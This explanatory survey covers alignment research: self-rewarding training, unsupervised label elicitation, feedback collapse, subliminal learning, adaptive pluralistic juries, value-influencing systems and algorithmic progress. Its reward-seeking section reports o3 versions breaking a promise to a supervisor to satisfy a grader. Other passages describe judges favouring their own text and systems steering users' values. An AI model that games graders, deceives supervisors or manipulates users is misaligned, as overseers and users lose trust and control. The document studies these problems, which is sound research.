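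1. A separate, fixed model writes new prompts.
2. The model in training writes four answers to each prompt.
3. The same model scores each answer from 0 to 5 for qualities such as relevance and clarity. It does this three times, and a program averages the scores.
4. The model trains on pairs made of the best and worst answers. The training method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one, without a separate reward model.

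| | Human seed data only | One self-graded round | Two self-graded rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins against GPT-4 Turbo | 9.9% | 15.4% | 20.4% |
| Judge's agreement with human rankings | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| Average answer length | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 60.3% | 59.3% | 57.7% |

Meta's LLaMA-2-Chat, which learned from far more human feedback, won only 13.9% of its comparisons with GPT-4 Turbo. But GPT-4 judged these comparisons, and language models tend to favour long answers, so part of the gain may come from length. The researchers also compared 50 answers per model without knowing which model wrote them, and also preferred the later models.

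The model became a better judge mostly because of human data. Without the grading examples, which the researchers had filtered by human rankings, it agreed with people 65.1% of the time. Those examples raised agreement by 13.6 percentage points, and two rounds of self-grading raised it by another three.

Yuan and colleagues expected the gains to level off but stopped after two self-graded rounds. *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) found one reason gains level off. In Llama-3.1-8B, the difference in quality between preferred and rejected answers shrank to a ninth of what it had been, because the model's worst answers came to resemble its best. DPO makes the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, so when the two are nearly identical, these effects cancel out. The paper proposes building the pairs from answers by earlier and later versions of the model.

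Self-grading also did little for mathematics and logic, and *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) confirms this weakness. Yuan and colleagues concluded that their method mainly helps a model use what it already knows.

### Labels that predict one another

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, also try to bring out what a base model has already learned, as SELF-ALIGN and SAMI do. ICM gives the model a set of claims without answers and searches for the set of labels D with the highest score

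U(D) = α · P(D) − I(D)

P(D) measures how well the labels predict one another. For each claim, the model estimates the probability of that claim's label from all the other claims and their labels. P(D) is the sum of the natural logarithms of these probabilities. I(D) counts contradictions, such as "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" both labelled true. The constant α sets the balance between the two.

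Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four questions. Is it true that

1. lying is more harmless than honesty?
2. honesty is more harmless than lying?
3. cheating on software tests is more harmless than writing correct code?
4. writing correct code is more harmless than cheating on software tests?

The probabilities in this table are invented, α is 1, and each contradictory pair counts once.

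| Labels for 1–4 | Probability of each label, given the others | P(D) | Contradictions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| false, true, false, true | 0.90 | −0.42 | 0 | **−0.42** |
| true, false, true, false | 0.60 | −2.04 | 0 | −2.04 |
| true, false, false, true | 0.30 | −4.82 | 0 | −4.82 |
| true, true, true, true | 0.95 | −0.21 | 2 | −2.21 |

The model chooses the correct labels over their exact opposite only because it already associates honesty with harmlessness. Both sets are equally free of contradictions, so a model that had learned the reverse association would choose the opposite labels.

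Labelling everything true makes each label very easy to predict, so the penalty for contradictions has to rule it out, but in practice the penalty is too weak. Wen and colleagues start with α at 50, which in this example would give "all true" a higher score (about −12) than the correct labels (−21). The search therefore also fixes contradictions directly, by trying the consistent combinations of labels and keeping the best one.

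With thousands of claims, there are too many possible sets of labels to check them all, so ICM starts with about eight random labels and searches from there. It repeatedly picks a claim, gives it the label the model finds most likely, and repairs any contradictions. If the score rises, it keeps the change. If the score falls by Δ, it keeps the change with probability e^(−Δ/T), which helps it escape a bad start. T begins at 10 and falls as the search goes on. A change that lowers the score by one point has a 90% chance of being kept at T = 10 and a 37% chance at T = 1.

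### Results against human labels

Wen and colleagues trained Llama models on labels from different sources. The table shows the trained models' accuracy in per cent. The reference labels are the correct ones, except for helpfulness, where they come from one human rater per example.

| Task | Reference labels | GPT-4o's labels | ICM's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a school mathematics problem right? | 78.1 | 75.1 | 77.0 |
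| Is this claim true, or a common misconception? | 92.0 | 81.9 | 90.9 |
| Which answer is more helpful and harmless? | 65.5 | 65.2 | 68.0 |
| Which of two blog posts did a man write? | 80.5 | 77.0 | 79.7 |

ICM scored within about a point of training on the correct labels. On helpfulness, it beat individual raters when both were judged against the majority vote of four people. People were only 60% accurate on the blog posts, so training on human labels would have limited the model.

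The researchers then had the base version of Claude 4 Sonnet label 5,000 pairs of answers using a variant of ICM. They trained a reward model on those labels and used it to train an assistant. On average, the assistant scored as well as one trained with Anthropic's production-grade human labels. It did better on chat and safety but worse on mathematics and code. This is the most practical result in the paper, although the scores came from another Anthropic reward model rather than from people.

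### When coherence finds the wrong thing

ICM can only find a distinction that already stands out to the model. To show this, Wen and colleagues defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, but didn't tell the model. ICM did no better than guessing.

A more worrying problem is that these methods can fail when another feature of the data stands out more than the truth. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested several of them, including one related to ICM that needs less compute and produces labels of similar accuracy. When the prompt mentioned that a character agreed with one of two mathematical solutions, most methods lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy. Nearly every method sorted politicians' statements by political leaning, even when the prompt asked for factual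 correctness. The methods were also about as confident about political opinions, which have no correct label, as about arithmetic.

The study did not test ICM, which might do somewhat better. But all these methods share a problem. They look for coherent labels, and labels for "left-wing" and "right-wing" can predict one another as well as labels for "true" and "false". *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) defends coherence by arguing that a pretrained model is the best available approximation to the process that generates the data. That is a reason to expect good labels on average, but little reason to expect them where the model has a systematic bias.

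### Errors the judge shares

Majority voting is the simplest form of self-grading. A model answers a question many times, the most common answer counts as correct, and reinforcement learning rewards every attempt that gives it. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, work out what this does. If the model gives the majority answer with probability p, then training fully against that vote changes the probability to

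p′ = kp / (kp + 1 − p)

where k is greater than 1 and depends on how far training lets the model move. With k = 2, an answer that starts at 40% rises to 57%, then 73%, then 84%. Nothing in the formula depends on whether the answer is right.

Researchers trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 25 mathematics problems, one at a time, rewarding it for being certain. In 22 cases it became more certain of its first answer, whether right or wrong. It corrected two wrong answers and changed one right answer to a wrong one. On a full training set, training with majority voting at first did as well as training on correct answers, but then accuracy fell while the reward the model gave itself kept rising. Even with the most stable settings, training collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

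Grading answers against the majority can work early in training because wrong answers are usually scattered, so most of them are rejected even when the majority answer is wrong. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on imperfect rewards, describes a run in which only 37% of the majority answers were correct at the start, but 92% of the rewards were. As training makes the answers more alike, more wrong answers match a wrong majority and are rewarded. In another run, the share of correct rewards fell from 80% to 48% within about 260 steps.

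Researchers still disagree about when voting is safe. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) argues that it depends on whether errors across many problems share a component, because shared errors add up while unrelated ones partly cancel. Experiments in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) support this, since removing the shared direction from the updates prevented collapse and restoring it caused collapse. The paper also cites a finding that training was stable with 128 problems or fewer but went wrong with 512 or more. Stability also depends on the model. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), only a model specialised in mathematics stayed stable under majority voting, and only on mathematics.

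ICM is less prone to this spiral because it fixes its labels before the final training begins, but its mistakes stay in those labels. Wen and colleagues found that a model learned much less from equally accurate labels with random errors than from ICM's labels, probably because ICM's labels match the model's existing representation of the task. If so, ICM's remaining errors also fit that representation, and the model is unlikely to detect them.

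### A judge's own tastes

Judges can also have preferences unrelated to quality. *UDA* (2025) had several language models judge the same set of answers and compared each model's rating of its own answers with the other judges' ratings. The bias ranged from −38% to +90%, so some models rated their own answers lower than the other judges did. According to *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025), a 2024 study found that models that were better at recognising their own text also favoured it more. A model's high rating of its own answer may be deserved, so some studies described in *Who Judges Matters* (2026) use tasks with checkable answers to separate bias from quality.

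If a model in self-rewarding training scored all its own answers too highly by the same amount, this would do no harm, because every candidate comes from that model and their ranking would not change. The risk is that the model gives its most typical answers higher scores, so that training makes its later answers even more like them.

Such preferences can spread through data that look harmless, an effect Cloud and colleagues (2025) called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the original experiment. A "teacher" model is told to love cats and then continues lists of random numbers. A program removes anything except numbers. A "student", the same model without the instruction, trains on these lists and afterwards names cats as its favourite animal more often.

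Nief and colleagues found the effect fragile. With wolves, the share of answers naming the animal rose from 8.9% to 50.4% when the test began with the same standard instruction as the training examples, but only to 12.9% without that instruction. The effect disappeared when they trained all the parameters instead of a small added set. Cloud and colleagues, however, found it reliably in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, which they trained through OpenAI's service using a method that is not public. The effect also occurs with ordinary text. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), student models picked up a teacher model's preference from faithful paraphrases of unrelated sentences, and the effect was strong for two of five traits.

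*Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026) reports the experiment closest to self-grading. A student model wrote nonsense syllables or numbers, which were scored by a judge, a copy of the same model that had been given a favourite animal. The student saw only the scores. In 17 of 46 usable combinations of model, text and animals, the student's preferences shifted towards the judge's animal. The shifts were small, typically changing the relative likelihood of two animals' names by several per cent, and often did not alter which animal the student named. But judges that favoured rude or harsh answers did affect what students wrote. Kim and Choi detected no transfer when the judge came from a different model family, which is a reason to use such a judge even if it is no more accurate.

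### Learning what the grader wants

A model can also learn to aim at the grader's approval instead of the task. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) looked for this in versions of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training. They fine-tuned two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy was trained to believe that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other was trained to believe the reverse. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool, although breaking the promise was the way to complete the task.

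The late version broke its promise in 87% of cases when it believed the grader wanted the task finished, and in 9% when it believed the grader wanted honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The researchers also tested conflicts between the grader's preferences and those of users or leadership on trivial matters, such as which quotation marks to use in code. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader, while their choices in conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed much less. The trend was clear on two of the four main tests and mixed on the others.

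This study covers training with graders in general, so applying it to self-grading is an inference. A model that grades itself could easily work out what its grader rewards, but nobody has run the same test on such a model. A more accurate grader might not help either because, as Højmark and colleagues point out, a model that pursues approval and one that pursues what its developers want behave identically whenever the grader is right.

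### Outside checks

Defenders of self-grading reply that a model doesn't have to rely only on its own judgment. Checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. A computer can run a program against tests, or check a proof written in the formal language Lean, and neither check inherits the model's mistakes. *Checking the Checkers* describes a method that accepts a majority answer only after a check in Lean. With this method, one model averaged 35.40 on nine benchmarks, compared with 35.56 when trained on the correct answers.

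Even an unreliable checker can help if developers use it carefully. Only 25–39% of the answers that one tool-based checker approved were correct. Giving those answers extra weight in a majority vote still beat plain majority voting in all 15 comparisons, but discarding every answer the checker rejected made results worse. Methods that stabilise training without outside information delayed collapse but did not prevent it.

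Where no program can check the answer, people can label a small sample, but the choice of examples matters. In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) allowed correct labels for 20% of the examples. Training still collapsed when those examples were chosen at random. Their method instead selects questions where a correct label would change the training signal most. For example, five of eight attempts might agree on a wrong answer. If the other three are right, the correct label reverses every reward. If all eight are wrong, the label shows only that none deserves a reward, and the change is half as large by Wang and colleagues' measure. The size of the change isn't known before labelling, so small classifiers estimate it from the model's internal state and the pattern of its answers. With this method, training stayed stable and the results were much closer to those with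 full labels.

These successes are in mathematics and logic, where a correct label exists. For tasks that people cannot label, Canavan and colleagues tried training a model on easy examples, such as which of two numbers is larger, and applying the trained model to a hard task. With a 70-billion-parameter model, this ranked a safe series of computer commands above a malicious one 87% of the time, while no method that learned from unlabelled commands got above 75% when nearly all of those commands were safe. With an eight-billion-parameter model, the figure was only 67%. Wen and colleagues suggest using ICM to judge which answers follow a set of written principles, but people would still write the principles and check that the model interprets them as intended.

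## Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment: updating a model as human values change

Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment (APA) is a proposed way to keep a language model aligned with human values as they change, without retraining the model. It replaces the usual single reward model with a jury of small ones that vote on the model's possible answers, each fitted to one person's preferences. As values shift, developers survey new people and add them to the jury. Rachel Freedman of the University of California, Berkeley, published the method in 2026 with a small demonstration. APA is meant to make updates cheap, but it does not solve the harder problem that an AI system can change the human values it is supposed to follow.

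### Values then and values now

A system trained on human ratings or written principles, such as SELF-ALIGN's, continues to reflect the values people held when they gave the ratings or wrote the principles. *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values* (Tzeng and Dignum, 2025) gives growing concern for the environment as an example of a change such a system would miss.

A worse outcome is value lock-in, in which AI systems entrench the values of their time. Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, imagines that the researchers who founded the field at Dartmouth College in 1956 had built AI with their own values, and that it had become as widely used as chatbots are today. Its values would now look repressive, and its constant use would have slowed the shift away from them.

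Freedman expects developers to put off realigning their models because new preference data and training are expensive. This argument is less convincing for frontier models, which developers replace far more often than values usually change. But a replacement learns from people who have been using the old model. *ProgressGym* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes the resulting loop, in which a model picks up the views of its time and reinforces them in its users, whose feedback then trains the next model.

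*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) distinguishes learning what one wants from a change of values. If someone tries olives and likes them, the change is easy to handle because the later preference is better informed. But someone who adopts a new way of life may come to value different things, and then neither set of preferences is more rational than the other.

### How the jury works

APA has three stages. In the first, many people compare pairs of answers, and training finds a few shared components, v₁ to v_K, that explain how their preferences differ. Each component gives every answer a score. Person n's reward for answer a is a weighted sum of these scores:

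R_n(a) = w_n1 · v₁(a) + w_n2 · v₂(a) + … + w_nK · v_K(a)

The weights are never negative and add up to 1. As in an ordinary reward model, the difference between two rewards gives the probability that the person prefers one answer to the other.

In the second stage, the language model writes several candidate answers to a user's question. Each juror's reward model ranks them, and a voting rule picks the winner.

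The third stage comes later, when values may have shifted. Developers ask new participants some of the original questions and learn only their weights, keeping the components fixed. Freedman's first version has eight components, so each new juror adds eight numbers. In earlier work that she cites, as few as ten comparisons were enough to estimate one person's weights.

A revised version of the paper uses six components from a psychological questionnaire: care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity. One of its questions is whether children should obey their parents without question. Answer A is yes, even if the father is harsh, and is rated −1 for care and +2 for authority. Answer B is no, because blind obedience leaves children defenceless against abuse, and is rated +2 for care and −1 for authority. The example below uses only care and authority, with invented jurors.

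| Juror | Weight on care | Weight on authority | Reward for A | Reward for B | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | −0.4 | 1.4 | B |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.2 | A |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.4 | −0.4 | A |
| 2, after a new survey | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.8 | B |

The first jury chooses A by two votes to one. Years later, developers survey three new people. Two have the same weights as jurors 1 and 3, but the third cares more about harm to children than juror 2 did. The new jury chooses B by two votes to one, although the language model and the components have not changed.

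### The experiments

Freedman built the first version from PRISM, a 2023 data set in which 1,500 people from many countries compared chatbot answers. The 1,029 people with at least five recorded preferences became potential jurors.

Freedman tested the method on the past because nobody can survey people in the future. She used two language models that Qiu and colleagues had trained further, one on 16th-century texts and the other on 20th-century texts. Each model played ten characters, such as a Russian Orthodox monk, and chose between answers as each character would.

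Juries of ten then voted on three yes-or-no questions: whether women should have the same rights as men, whether husbands should control a couple's finances, and whether the state should try people accused of witchcraft. The PRISM jury gave the modern answer each time, and both historical juries gave the opposite one. A combined jury of 30 agreed with the historical juries, since two-thirds of its members were historical characters. The 20th-century jury's vote to try people for witchcraft is a reason to doubt that the characters were realistic.

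Freedman also offered ten longer answers to the question about women's rights and compared four voting rules:

- **Plurality** picks the answer with the most first places.
- **Instant runoff** repeatedly drops the answer with the fewest first places and passes those votes to each juror's next choice.
- **Borda count** gives points for every position in the ranking.
- **Copeland's method** picks the answer that wins the most head-to-head majority votes.

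Freedman prefers instant runoff because language models often write clusters of similar answers. Under plurality, near-copies split the vote of the jurors who like them, but under instant runoff an extra copy makes no difference. The table shows the number of the winning answer. Agreement is the average correlation between pairs of jurors' rankings, where 1 means the rankings are identical.

| Jury | Agreement | Instant runoff | Copeland | Borda | Plurality |
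|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16th century | 0.05 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 20th century | 0.26 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| PRISM | −0.09 | 2 | 9 | 2 | 5 |
| All three | 0.05 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Depending on the voting rule, the PRISM jury could choose Answer 2, that God and nature gave men and women distinct roles, or Answer 9, which raises the question of whether the law should classify people as men and women at all. The ten jurors disagreed almost as much as ten people can, with an average correlation close to the minimum of −1/9 (about −0.11), so almost any choice of winner is arbitrary.

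The juries' choices among the long answers also conflict with their yes-or-no votes. The 20th-century jury had voted against equal rights, but it chose answer 4, which begins with "Yes" and calls for rethinking marriage, property and citizenship. The PRISM jury had voted for equal rights, but two of the four rules selected answer 2 for it. The reward models may be responding to length or style as well as moral content. Freedman presents the experiment as an illustration. It shows that the parts of the method work together, but not that the jury's votes represent anyone's values.

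She also argues that a diverse jury makes it harder for the language model to get high scores by exploiting flaws in a reward model. The jury's diversity protects less than it seems to, because all the jurors use the same component scores. If a flattering tone adds one point to all eight component scores, it adds one point to every juror's reward, whatever the weights.

### Values outside the components

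New weights can only rebalance concerns that the components already measure. Suppose two answers recommend the same holiday, one by train and one by plane, and score identically on every component. Each juror then gives both the same reward, so the jury predicts a 50/50 split even if nine in ten people have come to prefer the train. The error bound in Freedman's revised paper does not cover this case, because it measures only how well the jury tracks values that the fixed components can express.

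The first version also handles reversals in values poorly because its weights cannot be negative. A juror can stop caring about deference to authority but cannot come to dislike it unless another component rewards defiance.

Developers could detect such failures by checking how well the refitted jury predicts new people's choices. But APA takes its survey questions from the original data set, which may not cover the new concern. In that case, developers would have to write new questions and, if the predictions were poor, learn new components, the resource-intensive step that APA is meant to avoid. The jury also chooses only among answers that the language model proposes, so a newly popular view cannot win unless one of those answers expresses it.

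### Splitting tasks and switching policies

A jury fitted to human comparisons is of little use when people cannot judge the answers. *Superalignment with Dynamic Human Values* (Mai, Kaczér et al., 2025) proposes training a very capable planner to split hard tasks into parts that an AI of roughly human ability can solve and judge. The planner is rewarded for a correct overall result and for good marks from the human-level AI on the parts. Developers regularly retrain the human-level AI on fresh human feedback, so that its marks pass any change in human values on to the planner.

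The weak point is how the parts fit together. In the paper's example, an agent has to book a restaurant that suits a whole group. It can ask people what they like, find a restaurant they all like, and book it. It could also book every restaurant that anyone mentions, then look for one they all like. Each step is harmless by itself, but the second plan leaves unwanted bookings. Mai and colleagues hope that planners trained on well-judged parts will learn to combine them well, and suggest ways to test this, but they ran no experiments.

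In *Adaptive Alignment*, Harland, Dazeley and colleagues propose training several policies (ways of behaving) in advance, using a form of reinforcement learning that keeps different objectives separate. The system then switches between policies as a user's preferences shift. Switching should be quick, but like APA, the system can only adapt in directions its developers prepared for.

### When the system changes the person

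All these methods treat people's values as something to measure and follow, but technology also shapes values. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) cites a randomised study from before the 2018 US elections in which people who gave up Facebook became less politically polarised and reported greater well-being. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) examines what an AI system should aim for when it can shape people's values.

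They extend the Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model for reinforcement learning. In the standard model, an action changes the state of the world, and a fixed reward function scores the result. Carroll and colleagues add θ, the person's current preferences, beliefs and emotions. The AI's action a now affects both the next state s′ and the person's next frame of mind θ′, with probability

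T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

and the reward R_θ depends on θ. The same event can therefore be good by a person's old preferences and bad by the new ones, and the model doesn't say which should count.

In one of their examples, a recommender system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob currently hates such material and would score each showing −100. After one showing he becomes a believer and scores each further one +100. If leaving Bob alone scores zero, ten showings in a row are worth

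- −100 + 9 × 100 = **800** by the preferences Bob has at each moment
- 10 × 100 = **1,000** by the preferences he ends up with
- 10 × −100 = **−1,000** by the preferences he started with.

A system that maximises either of the first two totals will turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Recommender systems trained on clicks come close to maximising the first. Ordinary training from human feedback is closer to maximising the second, because raters judge an answer after reading it, which rewards a model for winning them over by flattery or by hiding information.

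Scoring by Bob's original preferences protects him here only because he started out sceptical. If he had started as a believer, the system would keep showing him conspiracy theories and would steer him back towards them if he began to have doubts. Retraining the system might not help, because he would ask for more conspiracy theories.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules in all.

| Rule: score events by… | What goes wrong |
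|---|---|
| preferences at each moment | It pays to make people easier to please. |
| final preferences | Any influence counts as good if people end up approving. |
| initial preferences | People can't change their minds, and the AI may still change them as a side effect. |
| the preferences people would have had without the AI | The AI gives up on helping people improve on these preferences, and harmful influence is still possible. |
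| preferences at each moment, with no influence on them allowed | In most of the examples, the AI can only do nothing. |
| the next step only | Quick tricks such as clickbait still pay, and the AI can't plan. |
| one set of preferences chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose it, and the AI may still move people away from it. |
| every set of preferences a person could come to have, none of which may prefer that the AI had done nothing | Often only doing nothing passes. |

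Derek's case is an example of the side effect in the third row. His great ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life. An assistant that serves his original ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, even after he becomes miserable and wants something else.

No formula of this kind can separate good influence from bad, because both can produce the same numbers. Suppose the system offers piano lessons to a child instead of conspiracy theories to Bob. The child hates the first lesson and loves all the later ones. The child's scores could match Bob's exactly, but most people would approve of the lessons.

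These toy examples, in which preferences are known, prove that each rule can fail but don't show how often it would. APA's jury scores one answer at a time, so the vote itself doesn't reward the system for changing people over months. But if the system changes people's values by accident, the next survey will record the new values and the next jury will enforce them.

### Limits on influence

Kanwal and Tran reply that influence is unavoidable and often welcome, as in education, so the task is to set limits on it. Their system tries to improve a person's well-being, subject to five constraints:

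- **Inner coherence:** it must not set a person's immediate wants, goals, identity and values against one another too much.
- **Reflective endorsement:** the person must broadly approve of what happened when looking back on it.
- **Bounded influence:** it must not move preferences too far or too fast.
- **Epistemic integrity:** it must not increase factual errors in the beliefs behind a person's preferences.
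- **Empowerment under uncertainty:** the less sure it is of what a person wants, the more it should keep that person's options open.

The fourth constraint distinguishes Bob from the piano pupil, because conspiracy theories give Bob false beliefs and piano lessons don't give the pupil any. This improves on rules based only on preferences, such as the second constraint, which would not have protected Bob because he approves of his new views. But the fourth constraint does not help with Derek, since someone can stop enjoying poetry without being wrong about any fact.

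For bounded influence, Kanwal and Tran compare a person's expected preferences under the AI with those under a baseline, such as no intervention. With Δ(t) as the distance between the two at time t, they require

Δ(0) + Δ(1) + … + Δ(T) ≤ B

where B is the total influence allowed. The sum treats lasting change harshly. If an AI permanently moves someone's weight on authority from 0.6 to 0.5, it uses up 0.1 of the budget every month, or 1.2 in a year. A jump of 0.4 that fades after a month uses only 0.4. A second limit applies to Δ at each single moment. It is meant to control the speed of change, but it actually caps the distance from the baseline, however slowly the person got there.

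The choice of baseline matters a lot. Kanwal and Tran suggest a human tutor as a possible baseline in education, and they accept that "no intervention" is a poor one for someone already addicted. They leave the baseline, distance measure and budget open, and they have not tested the framework.

### Learning from nine centuries of text

Qiu and colleagues take a more ambitious approach in ProgressGym, a set of tests for whether an AI can learn how human morality changes and predict how it will change next. They collected 38 gigabytes of text from 1221 to 2022 and further trained the 8-billion-parameter and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 on each century's writing. The resulting 18 models stand in for people of their time. The researchers describe each model's values with 19 numbers, calculated from its answers to a 5,104-item questionnaire.

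The first of three tests, Follow, requires an AI to match each century's values as they change. In Predict, the AI sees values up to a certain century and scores higher the closer its predictions are to the values of later centuries. Coevolve adds the feedback loop by also training the stand-in for humanity on the AI's output. Its score depends on where the human values end up.

The simplest method realigns the AI in every century with that century's preferences. Another extends past trends and aligns the AI with the preferences predicted to come next, and Qiu and colleagues tried a simpler and a more complex version. With direct preference optimisation, realignment scored 7.03 on Follow, the simpler trend method 6.95 and the more complex one 6.68. Realignment also scored highest on Predict, with 31.7 against 31.3 and 30.1, although the trend methods are meant for prediction. On Coevolve,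 the more complex trend method scored higher than realignment, 39.0 to 36.7, but realignment reached 38.6 when it used a reward model instead. The researchers call the results exploratory.

The researchers also report that the stand-in models have limited ability to reflect historical trends in values, and almost all the documents are in English. Freedman's simulated jurors came from the same family of models, so they share these weaknesses.

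A deeper problem is how the tests define progress. Qiu and colleagues say they assume no direction in advance, but Predict and Coevolve reward closeness to the values of later centuries. If people in some later century had become crueller, an AI would score well for anticipating their cruelty. The tests can show whether an AI predicts moral change, but people still have to judge whether the change was for the better.

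### Who decides that a change is an improvement?

Evidence can settle part of this question. If someone changes their mind because they learned a fact or dropped a false belief, others can check the facts. In other cases the person concerned seems the natural judge, but another example from Carroll and colleagues shows how quickly that becomes difficult. Alice asks an assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order fast food. Both instructions come from Alice, and the first told the assistant to refuse requests like the second. The assistant could ask her to confirm, or wait a day, but it must eventually follow one instruction or the other.

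When APA is applied to a whole society, the people who run the system make many of these decisions through technical settings. Freedman acknowledges that the choice of jurors, questions and voting rule determines whose values count, and warns that an "appearance of democratic legitimacy" could hide unrepresentative results. Developers also affect how quickly the model updates, because they must decide how many seats to leave to the old jurors when APA adds new ones to the pool.

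Suppose support for some view jumps from 40% to 60%, and the developer replaces a fifth of the jurors each year. After t years, the jury's support is

60% − 20% × 0.8ᵗ

which is 47% after two years and first passes 50% in the fourth. A two-year moral panic would never win a majority on this jury, but a lasting improvement would also have to wait until the fourth year. Replacing the whole jury every year would remove the delay and the protection together. No survey can say which is better, because the answer depends on whether the new view is an improvement.

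Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic, because people help friends and children whose wishes change without a theory of which wishes should take priority. But a company that sets the jury for a widely used model influences millions of people, while a friend influences only a few, who can argue back or go elsewhere. The company therefore has a much stronger duty to publish its rules and let outsiders challenge them.

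## Unequal access to computing power

The Tiny Recursive Model trained for three days on four chips. Steerling-8B trained for about three weeks on 320 chips, and a weight-sparse model of the same ability would need at least 100 times as much computing power. Most university researchers can afford only the first of these experiments. This holds back alternatives to scale less if small experiments can show how an idea would work in a large model.

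### Where a 22,000-fold gain came from

Algorithmic progress means reaching the same performance with less training compute, through better designs, training methods or data. A 2024 study led by Anson Ho of the research group Epoch AI estimated that such progress reduced the compute needed for language models by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues looked for the individual improvements behind that number.

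The researchers started with a small transformer, changed one component at a time, and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same loss. Most improvements saved less than half the compute. Together, they gave a gain of 7.9×, including the move to transformers from the older design described below. Multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7×, so the improvements partly overlap. They then added published estimates for three improvements they had not tested: better data (3×), better ways of cutting text into tokens (1.6×), and mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token (2×). That brought the total to about 76×, leaving a factor of almost 300 unexplained.

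Their explanation is that some improvements help more in larger training runs. Before the transformer, the standard design for language was the long short-term memory network (LSTM), which reads text one token at a time and carries a summary forward. Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers of several sizes, from 1.6 million parameters to 20.5 million for LSTMs and 29 million for transformers. To reach a fairly high loss, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer. To reach a lower loss, which takes more compute, it needed 29 times as much.

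This happens when the two designs follow scaling laws with different exponents. If the loss above its minimum falls as C^−α for the old design and as C^−β for the new one, the compute saving grows in proportion to

C^(1 − α/β)

A modern transformer and one with 2017-style components had nearly equal scaling exponents, so the improvements made to transformers since 2017 reduce the compute needed by about the same factor for small and large models.

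The other improvement that grows with scale is the corrected balance between parameters and training data. For this one, the researchers used a calculation instead of new training runs. The old and new advice nearly agree for models of the size that Kaplan and colleagues tested in 2020, but diverge for larger ones.

The table shows the estimated gains at 1.3 × 10²² operations, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023. Because the gains multiply, each gain's share is its logarithm divided by the logarithm of the total gain.

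| Improvement | Gain | Share of the log gain |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352× | 72% |
| Rebalancing parameters and data | 3.7× | 16% |
| All other improvements studied | 2.6× | 12% |
| **Total** | **about 3,360×** | **100%** |

Two changes account for 88% of the gain that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct. Their total is 6.5 times smaller than the original estimate. They suggest that better data, smaller innovations or errors in their own extrapolation could explain the difference.

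### How reliable is the extrapolation?

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a review by Ho, points out that the LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ operations. The estimate for 2023 therefore extends about five orders of magnitude beyond the data, so a small error in the exponent has a large effect. Over that range, the saving increases 56-fold if it grows as C^0.35, but 18-fold if it grows as C^0.25. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the exponents by 25% in each direction, the same two changes still made up most of the gain.

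The LSTMs may also have been poorly tuned. Researchers have spent years working out how to scale transformers, but Gundlach and colleagues found very little published work on scaling LSTMs, and they accept that better settings might narrow the difference. Larger experiments would help, but after talking to Gundlach, Ho had the impression that the project was short of computing power.

The general finding is better supported than the 352× figure. An earlier study of speech models also found that transformers improve faster with scale than LSTMs do.

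### What a small test can miss

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers. A mixture-of-experts model might be 1.1 times as efficient as an ordinary one in a training run of 10²⁰ operations and four times as efficient at 10²⁵. A university group working at the smaller scale would see a saving of about 9%, which slightly worse training settings could easily hide. The group might then reasonably drop an idea that would cut a large developer's training costs by three-quarters. Gundlach and colleagues add that some ideas could even make small models worse and large ones better.

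Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5 at OpenAI, as saying that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". A small group with a promising result may therefore struggle to convince a large developer to try the idea.

Scale can also delay the discovery of mistakes. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests that researchers took until 2022 to correct the balance between parameters and data partly because the error made little difference before training runs became huge.

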